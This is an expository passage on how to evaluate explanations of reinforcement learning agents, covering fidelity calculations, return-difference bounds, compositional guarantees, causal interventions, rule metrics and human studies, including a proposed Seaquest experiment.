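A two-layer explanation can name the wrong skill, predict the wrong move, or do both. Suppose the upper layer names a Seaquest agent's skill correctly in 95 per cent of the states the agent visits, and the surrogate underneath matches the agent's joystick move in 90 per cent. In the worst case, the two kinds of error never coincide, and both layers are right in 100 − 5 − 10 = 85 per cent of states. If the errors are independent, the figure is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 per cent. In the best case, every wrong skill name falls in a state where the predicted move is also wrong, and the figure is 90 per cent.

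Whether the layers make errors in the same states hardly matters when they are this accurate, but it matters much more when they are weak. Two layers that are each right in 70 per cent of states could both be right in anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent of them.

Small error rates also compound over the steps of a plan. If the explanation is right on 85.5 per cent of steps and its errors are independent, it gets ten steps in a row right only 21 per cent of the time.

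The two layers need separate tests. A submarine may go up to breathe or to shoot a shark, so a correct prediction of "up" doesn't confirm that the agent is surfacing. With a NEXUS agent, researchers can record which skill is running and compare it with the explanation. An ordinary network has no skills to record, so researchers first have to decide what counts as surfacing, such as reaching the surface within 50 steps. The 95 per cent would then measure how well the upper layer predicts behaviour, but would give little evidence about what happens inside the network.

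### Which states belong in the test?

All these percentages depend on the states in the test. For example, an explanation might be right in 99 per cent of ordinary Seaquest states but in only 10 per cent of those with low oxygen. It would score 97.2 per cent on recorded states if 2 per cent of them had low oxygen, but 54.5 per cent on a test set in which half did. Both figures are correct, but a reader would learn more from separate scores for the two kinds of state.

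The usual choice is to count each state as often as the agent visits it. Theoretical work often uses a discounted version of this count:

$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)$$

Here $\Pr(s_t = s)$ is the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 100 steps carry 63 per cent of the weight, so in a game of several thousand steps, the later steps have almost no effect on this measure.

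The score also depends on whose visits we count. To explain an existing agent, it is natural to count the states that agent visits. If the surrogate will take control, the states it reaches by itself matter too, as the crashed landings in LunarLander showed. A state the agent hardly ever visits adds almost nothing to the score, even if it is the emergency the reader cares about.

### What does 99 per cent agreement guarantee?

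A surrogate that agrees with the agent almost everywhere can still lose nearly all of its return, like the Seaquest surrogate that never surfaced. Garrido-Merchán proves a limit on this loss. Let $T$ be the teacher, always taking its most probable action, and let $S$ be the student. $J$ is a policy's expected return from the start of the game, $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, and $\epsilon$ is the share of the teacher's visits (weighted by $d_T$) in which the student chooses a different action. Then

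$$|J(T) - J(S)| \le \frac{2R_{\max}\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $R_{\max} = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the right-hand side is 0.02 ÷ 0.0001 = 200. Rewards between −1 and 1 produce returns between −100 and 100, so the returns of any two policies differ by at most 200 anyway, and 99 per cent agreement guarantees nothing here. The bound guarantees a difference of at most 1 only if the student disagrees with the teacher in no more than one visit in 20,000.

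The bound is so loose because it treats every disagreement as the worst possible mistake. With a discount factor of 0.99, a game is worth about 100 undiscounted steps, and the student disagrees on one of them. The bound assumes that this single action replaces the best possible future with the worst, which lowers the return by 200. Failing to surface might lower it by nearly that much, while patrolling empty water in the other direction would barely change it, but the bound counts both mistakes equally.

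### Adding up what each disagreement costs

A better estimate weighs each disagreement by its cost. This requires the advantage of an action, which is how much the return would change if the agent took that action once and the student made every later choice:

$$A_S(s,a) = Q_S(s,a) - V_S(s)$$

$V_S(s)$ is the return the student expects from state $s$. The advantage of the student's own action is zero, since that action changes nothing.

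The difference between the two policies' returns then follows from replacing the student with the teacher one step at a time:

1. The student plays the whole game. The expected return is $J(S)$.
2. The teacher chooses the first action, and the student chooses the rest. By the definition of advantage, the expected return changes by the average of $A_S(s_0, a_T)$, where $a_T$ is the teacher's action.
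3. The teacher chooses the first two actions. Compared with the previous game, only the second choice is new. It comes one step later, so it adds $\gamma$ times the average of $A_S(s_1, a_T)$.
4. Each further step adds another such term, with one more factor of $\gamma$. Eventually the teacher plays the whole game, and the expected return is $J(T)$.

Adding up the changes gives the performance-difference identity, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Because the terms are zero wherever the two policies agree, only the set $D$ of states in which they disagree remains:

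$$J(T) - J(S) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s \in D} d_T(s)\,A_S(s, a_T(s))$$

This is exact. If the student disagrees in 1 per cent of visits and the teacher's action would be better by 0.5 each time, the teacher's return is higher by 100 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5. The worst-case bound uses 200 instead of 0.5 for each disagreement, which gives 100 × 0.01 × 200 = 200.

Garrido-Merchán's advantage-gap certificate is the same sum with every advantage made positive:

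$$|J(T) - J(S)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s \in D} d_T(s)\,|A_S(s, a_T(s))|$$

Gains and losses can no longer cancel, so the certificate can exceed the true difference. If the teacher's action is better by 0.5 in half of the disagreements and worse by 0.5 in the other half, the returns are equal but the certificate is 0.5. If all the advantages have the same sign, the certificate equals the true difference.

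### The key-and-door experiment

Garrido-Merchán tested the certificate on a small DoorKey-like game whose first room is four cells high and three wide. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 per step. The game has 16,944 reachable states, so a computer can list them all and calculate every return exactly, without playing any games.

Garrido-Merchán copied each of 30 teachers, 15 fully trained and 15 whose training stopped early, into a program of clauses. An extra stage then edited the programs, keeping an edit only if it raised the exact return. The table gives averages over the middle half of each set of 15 runs. The last column counts the runs in which the teacher's action was never better than the student's where they disagreed.

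| Program | Disagreement | Worst-case bound | Certificate | True difference in return | Teacher's action never better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from fully trained teachers | 5.0% | 994 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 15 of 15 |
| Copied from undertrained teachers | 29.2% | 5,780 | 0.739 | 0.366 | 5 of 15 |
| The same programs after editing | 31.5% | 6,240 | 0.573 | 0.573 | 14 of 15 |

No two policies in this game can differ by more than 198, so all three worst-case bounds are useless. For the fully trained teachers, the certificate was tighter by a median factor of about 13,700 and matched the true difference.

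The difference of 0.073 is in the student's favour. All 15 of these programs beat their teachers and reached the best possible return, 0.812, with six clauses. The higher return is a drawback in an explanation, as it was for the students that beat their teacher in LunarLander. In those 5 per cent of visits the program acts sensibly where the teacher does not, so it hides the teacher's mistakes.

After at most two edits each, the copies of the undertrained teachers reached the best possible return in 14 of 15 runs and 0.811 in the other, but they disagreed with the teachers slightly more than before. When the teachers played with their usual randomness, the edited programs matched the teachers' most probable action in only about 71 per cent of visits. Garrido-Merchán therefore calls the result a repaired program rather than a faithful clone.

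Exact evaluation also means that it doesn't matter who proposes an edit. Claude's repairs, for example, raised the returns of three programs from 0.498, 0.498 and 0.344 to the best possible return. Claude traced the fault to the clause for walking to the key, which didn't apply next to the door, so an agent without the key got stuck there. A random search fixed the same programs, but had to evaluate 65, 98 and 57 candidates.

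Calculating the certificate requires the student's value in every state and the teacher's visits to every state, and anyone who has those can calculate both returns directly. The certificate therefore isn't needed to find the size of the difference between them. The sum behind it is more useful because it shows which states the difference comes from. For a layered explanation, one could add up the terms separately for wrong skill names and for wrong moves within the right skill, and see which layer contributes more to the difference. Garrido-Merchán's programs have no skills, so the experiment doesn't test this.

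The method also needs a small environment whose rules are fully known. It solves a system with one equation per state, and in the simplest approach, ten times as many states require about a thousand times as much computation. For a game like Seaquest, researchers have to estimate returns from sample games, which leaves a margin of error.

### Guarantees for a planner and separate rooms

A guarantee may be easier to get if researchers can check the agent's parts one at a time. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) presents a new agent of this kind for environments made up of rooms. The method assumes a map that shows which rooms connect, but not what happens inside them. Reinforcement learning trains a policy for each direction in which the agent might leave a room. When the agent enters a room, a planner picks an exit, and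 the policy for that exit controls the agent until it leaves.

To plan, Delgrange and colleagues need to know how likely each policy is to reach its exit safely. They train a simplified model of the rooms together with the policies. The model has a limited number of abstract states, and the policies see only these states, so a computer can calculate exactly how likely each policy is to succeed in the model.

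The planner then treats each room as a single step, whose probability of success is the policy's discounted chance of leaving by the intended exit. The planning problem therefore grows with the number of rooms and doors, however complicated the rooms are. If the agent spends three steps in each of two rooms, the discounts multiply to $\gamma^3 \times \gamma^3 = \gamma^6$, the correct discount for six steps. The chances also depend on which door the agent entered by, since a policy that works from the left door may run into danger from the right one. This partly addresses the problem of multiplying the success rates of DoorKey skills, where one skill could leave the agent badly placed for the next.

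All of this holds in the model, so the guarantee has to cover the difference between the model and the real rooms. Delgrange and colleagues measure it with a transition loss $L$, the average distance between the model's probabilities for the next abstract state and the true ones. If a door is really clear with probability 0.7 and blocked with probability 0.3, and the model gives 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1. For a single policy, the predicted value $\bar V$ and the true value $V$ from the start then satisfy

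$$|V - \bar V| \le \frac{L \times \text{average episode length}}{1-\gamma}$$

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Delgrange and colleagues estimate $L$ from recorded steps. The estimate has a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, meaning that it holds with a chosen confidence and margin. By their formula, about 15,000 steps are enough for 95 per cent confidence that $L$ is at most 0.01 above the estimate. They also prove that small losses in the separate rooms lead to accurate predictions for the whole agent.

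The assumptions are considerable. Researchers must have a simulator for the rooms, and every episode must eventually end and start again. The abstraction must never merge a dangerous state with a safe one, or a goal state with any other. Training must have covered the situations the planner puts the agent in. The theorem for the whole agent contains a constant of unspecified size and needs a further term for errors in predicting how the agent enters each room.

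In practice, the bound is too large to guarantee anything. Values lie between 0 and 1, but even with a loss of only 0.01, episodes of 50 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 0.01 × 50 × 100 = 50. The measured upper limits on the loss were far higher, from 0.48 to 0.78 in a grid world and from 0.32 to 0.48 in the video game Doom. These estimates may be high partly because the enemies in these environments move partly at random, rather than because of errors in the model. The estimate is 1 minus the average probability that the model gave to what happened next, so even a perfect model of a coin toss would get 0.5.

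The experiments therefore give a better idea of how accurate the predictions are than the bounds do. The table compares the predicted value with the value measured by running the agent. Both values are discounted, so they are lower than the success rate.

| Environment | Success rate | Predicted value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 11 enemies, 1 life point | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
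| Grid, 9 rooms, 11 enemies, 3 life points | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 23 enemies, 3 life points | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 23 enemies, 5 life points | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 47 enemies, 7 life points | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 rooms, 8 enemies | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 8 rooms, 14 enemies | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 8 rooms, 20 enemies | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

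The Doom predictions are impressively close, especially as Delgrange and colleagues kept the same policies and model when they added enemies. Four of the five grid predictions are more than 20 times too high, although Delgrange and colleagues call them consistent with the measurements. The model seems mainly to have underestimated how long successful runs take. In the second row, a success rate of 70 per cent and a value of 0.010 imply that successful runs took roughly 400 steps or more, while the predicted value would fit about 50.

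Still, the agents worked, whereas an ordinary DQN with extra reward hints struggled to learn the nine-room grid at all. A plan from this system also comes with a testable forecast, which the DoorKey plan "key, door, square" lacked. The forecast covers only whether the agent gets through, not why it turned left inside a room.

### Does the explanation predict the effect of a push?

People can't always tell a cause from a correlation by watching an agent, as the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle showed. A stronger test is to intervene on the agent and see whether the explanation predicts what happens. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, bases the explanation itself on such interventions.

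Their method runs a finished policy many times and adds a small random push to every action before the agent carries it out. If the policy sets a motor to 0.50, for example, the motor might receive 0.53. The method records the states, actions, pushes and total reward, and reduces them to a causal model with one cause and one effect:

$$Z = W_1 + \omega(\text{pushes}), \qquad Y = \alpha Z + W_0$$

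$Y$ is the total reward. The method learns to calculate $Z$, a single number that summarises the states and actions of the whole episode. It also learns the function $\omega$, which converts all the pushes into one change in $Z$. The number $\alpha$ is the strength of the effect on the reward, and $W_0$ and $W_1$ are random variation.

For example, let $\alpha$ be 2, and let $\omega$ be 0.5 times the first push plus 0.1 times the second. Pushes of 0.2 and −0.1 should then change $Z$ by 0.09 and the total reward by 0.18 on average. If real episodes with these pushes show no such change, the simple model is wrong. Kekić and colleagues call this requirement "interventional consistency", meaning that pushing the real system and then summarising the result should give the same distribution as summarising first and then making the corresponding change in the simple model. Training makes the two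 distributions as similar as possible.

A flexible enough method might find several different summaries that pass this test, and a reader would not know which to believe. Kekić and colleagues prove that in systems where random variation and pushes add to each variable, there is at most one exact summary, apart from the choice of units and zero point. They also construct systems that have an exact summary. A real robot will usually allow only an approximate one, which the proof doesn't cover.

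They tried the method on artificial causal models, a pendulum and a robot that plays table tennis, and report that it revealed behavioural patterns, biases and failure modes in the trained policies.

The method explains why episodes go well or badly, not why the policy chose an action. The policy keeps reacting after each push, so a push that it easily corrects will appear unimportant. Small pushes also make sense only for actions with a continuous range, not for discrete ones such as moving a joystick left. For agents with skills, researchers could force a different skill instead. If an explanation implies that a Seaquest agent would run out of oxygen if it fought for another 100 steps, they could keep the fighting skill running for that long and check whether it does.

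### Scoring logical rules

Agreement and return evaluate an explanation as a policy, regardless of its wording. Two methods from 2026 also examine the content of the rules or sentences.

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, learn logical rules from an agent's recorded behaviour, using predicates that a person has defined. They propose four measures for such rules:

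- The activation rate shows how well the rules for each action match what the agent does.
- Feature coverage shows how much each predicate matters in the agent's decisions.
- Syntactic distance compares how two sets of rules are written.
- Semantic distance compares what two sets of rules mean.

The two distances can differ widely. "Surface if oxygen is low" and "surface if oxygen is not low" are almost identical as text but recommend surfacing in opposite situations. "Surface if oxygen is low" and "surface unless oxygen is sufficient" look less alike but mean the same thing if "sufficient" is the opposite of "low". Researchers can compare rules learned at different points in training to see whether an agent's strategy is still changing after its return has levelled off.

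Veronese and colleagues tested the measures on a road intersection, cooperating warehouse robots and a game with an adversary. They report that the measures showed how learning progressed for particular actions, which the total return did not reveal. With several agents, the measures also showed when they coordinated or specialised.

Separate figures for each action are better than a single fidelity score, because good rules for moving can't offset bad rules for surfacing. But Veronese and colleagues say the measures quantify "explainability", which seems too broad because none of the four involves a reader. The measures may also fail to reveal a missing predicate, such as one for the opponent's paddle in Pong.

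### Turning sentences into rules and running them

Explanations in ordinary sentences are easy to read but hard to test. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) address this by converting the sentences back into rules that can be used to choose actions.

A user asks a question, such as when the agent will take a certain action. A language model translates the question into a database query, which finds the relevant recorded states. The method converts the numbers in these states into levels such as "low" and "high", groups similar states and drops the rarest combinations in each group. What the remaining states in each group have in common becomes a condition, and a fixed template turns it into text. Terra and colleagues also tried having three language models write this text, but the models left out some information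 and made mistakes.

They first check the explanation itself. They count its conditions, since a long explanation is tiring to read, and how many of them appear under more than one action. If the explanation gives "oxygen is low" as a reason both for going up and for shooting, a reader can't tell which to expect. They also measure the share of recorded states that no condition covers. Then they run the rules on recorded states to see how often the rules match the agent, and in the environment to see how well the rules perform.

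Using the text to choose actions requires decisions that the text doesn't specify. When a condition appears under two actions, it gets a weight for each one based on the records, and the action with the higher total is selected. Terra and colleagues compare four ways to calculate the weight, and the choice of method can reverse which action is selected. Suppose oxygen is low in 40 recorded states, and the agent goes up in 30 of them and shoots in 10. Over the whole record, it goes up 300 times and shoots 20 times.

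| Weight | Go up | Shoot | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the low-oxygen states in which the agent takes the action | 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 | 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 | Go up |
| Share of the action's uses that occur when oxygen is low | 30 ÷ 300 = 0.10 | 10 ÷ 20 = 0.50 | Shoot |

The sentences are the same in both rows. When no condition covers a state, the rules use the nearest condition, measured as a distance between lists of numbers. A person reading the text is unlikely to do that, so good performance can partly come from this fallback rather than from the explanation. The share of uncovered states shows how often the fallback is used.

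Terra and colleagues tested the method in three public environments and on a telecommunications task. They report that the rules performed satisfactorily on certain tasks, and that two ways of refining the explanations improved their quality and reduced conflicts between conditions. Their method can also handle more predicates than Autonomous Policy Explanation, an older method whose computing time grows exponentially with the number of predicates. They suggest that the rules could replace the original agent where they perform well enough. The text would then describe the agent in use, provided it also stated the weights and the fallback.

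## Do layered explanations help people understand an agent?

Rules can match an agent perfectly and still not help a reader understand it. Researchers who show explanations to people measure whether people like an explanation, whether they feel that they understand the agent, and whether they can predict what it will do.

A person can like an explanation and feel that she understands the agent without being able to predict what it will do. Suppose she reads that a submarine is surfacing because its oxygen is low. She may like this better than a list of thresholds and feel that she now knows how the agent works, even if the agent ignores oxygen and is surfacing only because it has six divers aboard. Asking her to predict the agent's actions would expose the mistake. She would expect the submarine to surface when it had low oxygen and no divers, but it would keep fighting.

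Anyone who knows the game can often guess what a sensible agent will do, so a high prediction score means little without a comparison group that received no explanation.

### A robot in a group conversation

*HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) directly compared layered and flat explanations. Its robot takes part in conversations with two or three people. Whenever it speaks, it chooses whom to address (one person or everyone) and what kind of remark to make: a question, a statement, an acknowledgement, a follow-up question or an answer.

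A flat network picks one of the ten combinations in a single step. A hierarchical network first chooses whether to address one person or everyone, then whether to raise a new topic or respond, and then the exact kind of remark. The hierarchy made no significant difference to how well the networks reproduced the behaviour in recorded conversations.

The researchers fitted one decision tree to the flat network and one to each stage of the hierarchical network. To explain a choice, they gave the path through the tree or trees to a language model, GPT-5.4, which turned it into a text of about 150 words, half on whom the robot addressed and half on what it said.

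An explanation in stages suggests that the robot settles the first stage before it considers the next, but the hierarchical network doesn't work quite like that. It multiplies the probabilities along each complete path and takes the path with the highest product:

$$P(\text{path}) = P(\text{whom}) \times P(\text{new topic or response} \mid \text{whom}) \times P(\text{remark} \mid \text{both})$$

Suppose the first stage gives "everyone" a probability of 0.55 and "one person" 0.45. If the best continuation has a probability of 0.4 after "everyone" and 0.8 after "one person", the products are 0.22 and 0.36. The robot addresses one person, although the first stage favoured "everyone". A tree that imitated the first stage correctly would then explain a choice the robot didn't make. Nigro and colleagues don't report how often this happens, or how closely the trees match the networks.

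### What 20 participants liked and predicted

The researchers recruited 20 people online and showed each of them 14 short clips of the robot talking with two people. The study had three tasks:

1. Participants watched six clips, three with each kind of explanation. They rated statements such as "I can now understand the robot's behaviour better" and filled in a standard questionnaire about their satisfaction with the explanations.
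2. They watched four clips that stopped just before the robot spoke. They read an explanation of its next remark with the choice itself blanked out, and guessed whom it would address and what kind of remark it would make.
3. They watched four more clips of this kind and guessed without any explanation. Then they saw a hierarchical and a flat explanation side by side and chose the one that fitted the robot's behaviour better.

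| Outcome | Measure | Hierarchical | Flat | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | Times chosen, out of four | 2.60 | 1.50 | Yes (p = .014) |
| Liking | Satisfaction questionnaire | 3.59 | 3.34 | No |
| Feeling of understanding | Six statements, rated from 1 to 5 | 4.28 | 4.18 | No |
| Prediction | Correct guesses about the next remark | Not reported | Not reported | No; nor did either kind beat no explanation |

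Participants preferred the hierarchical explanation in 45 of the 80 choices and the flat one in 23. They judged both equally good in 7 and rejected both in 5. The averages in the table count "both" for each side, so the hierarchical explanation's average across the 20 participants is (45 + 7) / 20 = 2.60.

Nigro and colleagues write in their abstract that participants rated the hierarchical explanations as more helpful. The ratings for these explanations did tend to be higher, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

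The side-by-side choice was probably a more sensitive test than the ratings, because both explanations referred to the same clip. In the rating task, each kind of explanation came with its own clips, so participants who liked the robot's behaviour in one set might have rated those explanations more highly. In a separate study, 12 people talked to the robot in pairs, without explanations. They gave the hierarchical version higher average ratings on all six questions, for example 4.00 against 3.42 for appropriate behaviour, but none of these differences was significant either.

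Participants' preferences also don't measure which explanation was more faithful. Either the flat or the hierarchical network controlled the robot in each clip, so one explanation in every side-by-side pair described a network that had not chosen the remark. Participants could judge only whether an explanation seemed to fit what they saw.

The failure to predict is disappointing because the blanked-out text gave reasons for the choice that participants had to guess. Nigro and colleagues suggest that the task was inherently hard, since several remarks can be reasonable at the same point in a conversation, and that participants had little time to learn the robot's habits.

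The test was also small, with two guesses per participant and 40 in total for each kind of explanation. If about half of the guesses were right and all were independent, the margin of error on the difference between the two kinds would be about 22 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed an improvement of 10 points. The guesses made without any explanation were about different clips, which may have been easier or harder, so comparing them with the others is less reliable.

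### From trees to sentences

The texts may also have left out information a reader would need for prediction. Nigro and colleagues print one example of each kind, a hierarchical explanation based on three trees and 19 checks and a flat one based on a single tree and seven checks. The language model was told to use simple words and mention at most two of the most relevant features, so it omitted most of the conditions and all of the thresholds.

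Some of the reasons changed between the tree and the text. According to the text in the hierarchical example, the robot continued the topic partly because it had received a lot of attention. The tree's condition was much weaker, requiring only that the amount of speech directed at the robot be no more than about 0.9 standard deviations below average. The text is true, because the actual amount was two standard deviations above average, but an average amount would have led down the same branch, so a reader would learn the wrong rule.

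In the flat example, part of the stated reason is that the conversation had gone on for a while without becoming repetitive. The seven checks cover the length of one earlier remark, the kind and addressee of the latest one, and how much people had spoken to the participant on the left, but not repetition. The language model seems to have made this reason up or stretched the meaning of a condition.

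Two examples can't show how common such errors are, but participants had no way to spot them. Terra and colleagues had a similar problem when they let language models write up conditions, so they used a fixed template instead. A template is duller to read, and readers might well prefer a fluent text that is partly invented.

Both kinds of text also had the same layout, with one heading for whom the robot addressed and another for what it said, so even the flat explanation looked as if it had two parts. The study therefore didn't compare an explanation with visible layers against one without. In the hierarchical text, the reasons for each part came from a separate path, while in the flat text, one path was split between the two parts. This could explain the preference, because two parts with their own reasons probably read better than two parts that share a few.

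### How far does this carry over to reinforcement learning?

Nigro and colleagues trained the robot's networks by supervised learning on labelled recordings of conversations, so the robot learned to reproduce the remarks in those recordings. It had no reward to maximise, so the result applies to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

The layers also differ in how long they last. The robot goes through all its stages for each remark, whereas a skill in Seaquest can last for dozens of steps. Someone who knows that the submarine is surfacing has a good idea of where it will be 20 steps later, at least if the agent doesn't keep switching skills. Knowing that the robot is responding rather than starting a new topic narrows down only its next remark. Layers might therefore help people predict a reinforcement learning agent more than they helped with this robot, but an experiment would need to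 test this.

### Tracing a tree for MsPacman

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* reports a human study of an explanation for a reinforcement learning agent, but the explanation has no layers. Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning saw states from MsPacman together with the decision tree fitted to the PPO agent. In each of four trials, they had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers measured how long they took, how often their answers matched the tree's, and how much they trusted the tree on a scale from 1 to 5.

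This is a reasonable test of simulatability, but it scored participants against the tree's action, whether or not the agent would have done the same. Participants could have traced a tree with random actions at the ends of its branches just as accurately, and they would have learned nothing about the agent from it. To measure how well people can predict the agent, the researchers would have to score the answers against the agent's own actions. If a participant traces the tree correctly 95 per cent of the time and the tree matches the agent in 80 per cent of states, both would happen in about 76 per cent of cases, assuming the errors are independent.

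The study also had no comparison group. The researchers conclude that their approach substantially improves people's understanding of the agent, but showing an improvement requires a baseline, such as the answers of people who saw only the game. They describe a task in which people would watch pairs of clips, one with the original agent in control and one with the surrogate, and rate their trust in each. But the measures they list for the actual experiment include only a single trust rating for the tree.

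*ReShap* used the same design with 50 participants and a tree fitted to all the states the agent visited. In a worked example from the paper, the reader compares three unnamed features with three thresholds to arrive at action 7.

High trust isn't necessarily good. Both papers call their planned comparison a "trust calibration" task, and calibration would mean that people trust the agent when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. One overall rating can't measure this. If a tree is right in 60 per cent of states and people trust it completely, a better explanation would lower the rating.

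### A study that would settle the matter

Neither the conversation study nor the two MsPacman studies compares a layered explanation of a reinforcement learning agent with a flat one. A good experiment would use an agent that records which skill is running, so that the researchers know the right answer at both levels. NEXUS would be suitable, and nobody has reported testing it on people. Participants would watch the same Seaquest clips in one of four groups, with texts like these:

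| Group | Text for a clip in which the submarine goes up |
|---|---|
| No explanation | None |
| Flat | "It went straight up because oxygen is low and no enemy is above it." |
| Layered | "It is surfacing because oxygen is low. It went straight up because no enemy is above it." |
| Layered but false | "It is fighting because an enemy is close. It went straight up to line up a shot." |

The flat and layered texts contain the same predicates and are about equally long. Layered explanations usually come with better words, so if one group read about oxygen and another read about "feature 12", the experiment would test the vocabulary instead of the layers. The researchers would also write a false text that still looks plausible in the clip, to measure how much people's liking for an explanation depends on its truth. If participants rated the false text as highly as the true one, their ratings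 would be poor evidence that an explanation is good.

After the clips, participants would see new situations without any text and predict the agent's next skill and next move. The researchers would score these predictions against what the agent does, and report ordinary states separately from rare, critical ones, such as low oxygen with an enemy close by.

The agent should also behave unusually in at least one way. Most people would expect a submarine to surface when its oxygen is low, so they could predict a sensible agent's behavior from common sense. An agent that ignores its oxygen until it has rescued a diver would be a better test, because only people who had learned something about that agent would predict its behavior correctly.

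Experience with games matters for the same reason. *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured accuracy and subjective ratings in a pilot study with nine people from computer science. Most of them had played Breakout and Space Invaders but were not very familiar with the other games in the study. Researchers should therefore ask participants about their experience and assign them to groups at random, so that the people who have played a game such as Seaquest don't all end up in one group.

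The experiment would need many more people than these studies had. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group has to give about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

independent answers. For a rise from 50 to 60 per cent, this is 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 384. Answers from the same person aren't independent, because some people are simply better at the task. If each person answers 20 questions and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, the number has to grow by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 1,114 answers. That means 56 people per group, or 224 in all.

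Scoring predictions of skills and moves separately would also show which layer was useful. If the layered group predicted skills better than the flat group but moves no better, then the sentence about surfacing helped, and the researchers could try leaving out the sentence about going straight up.
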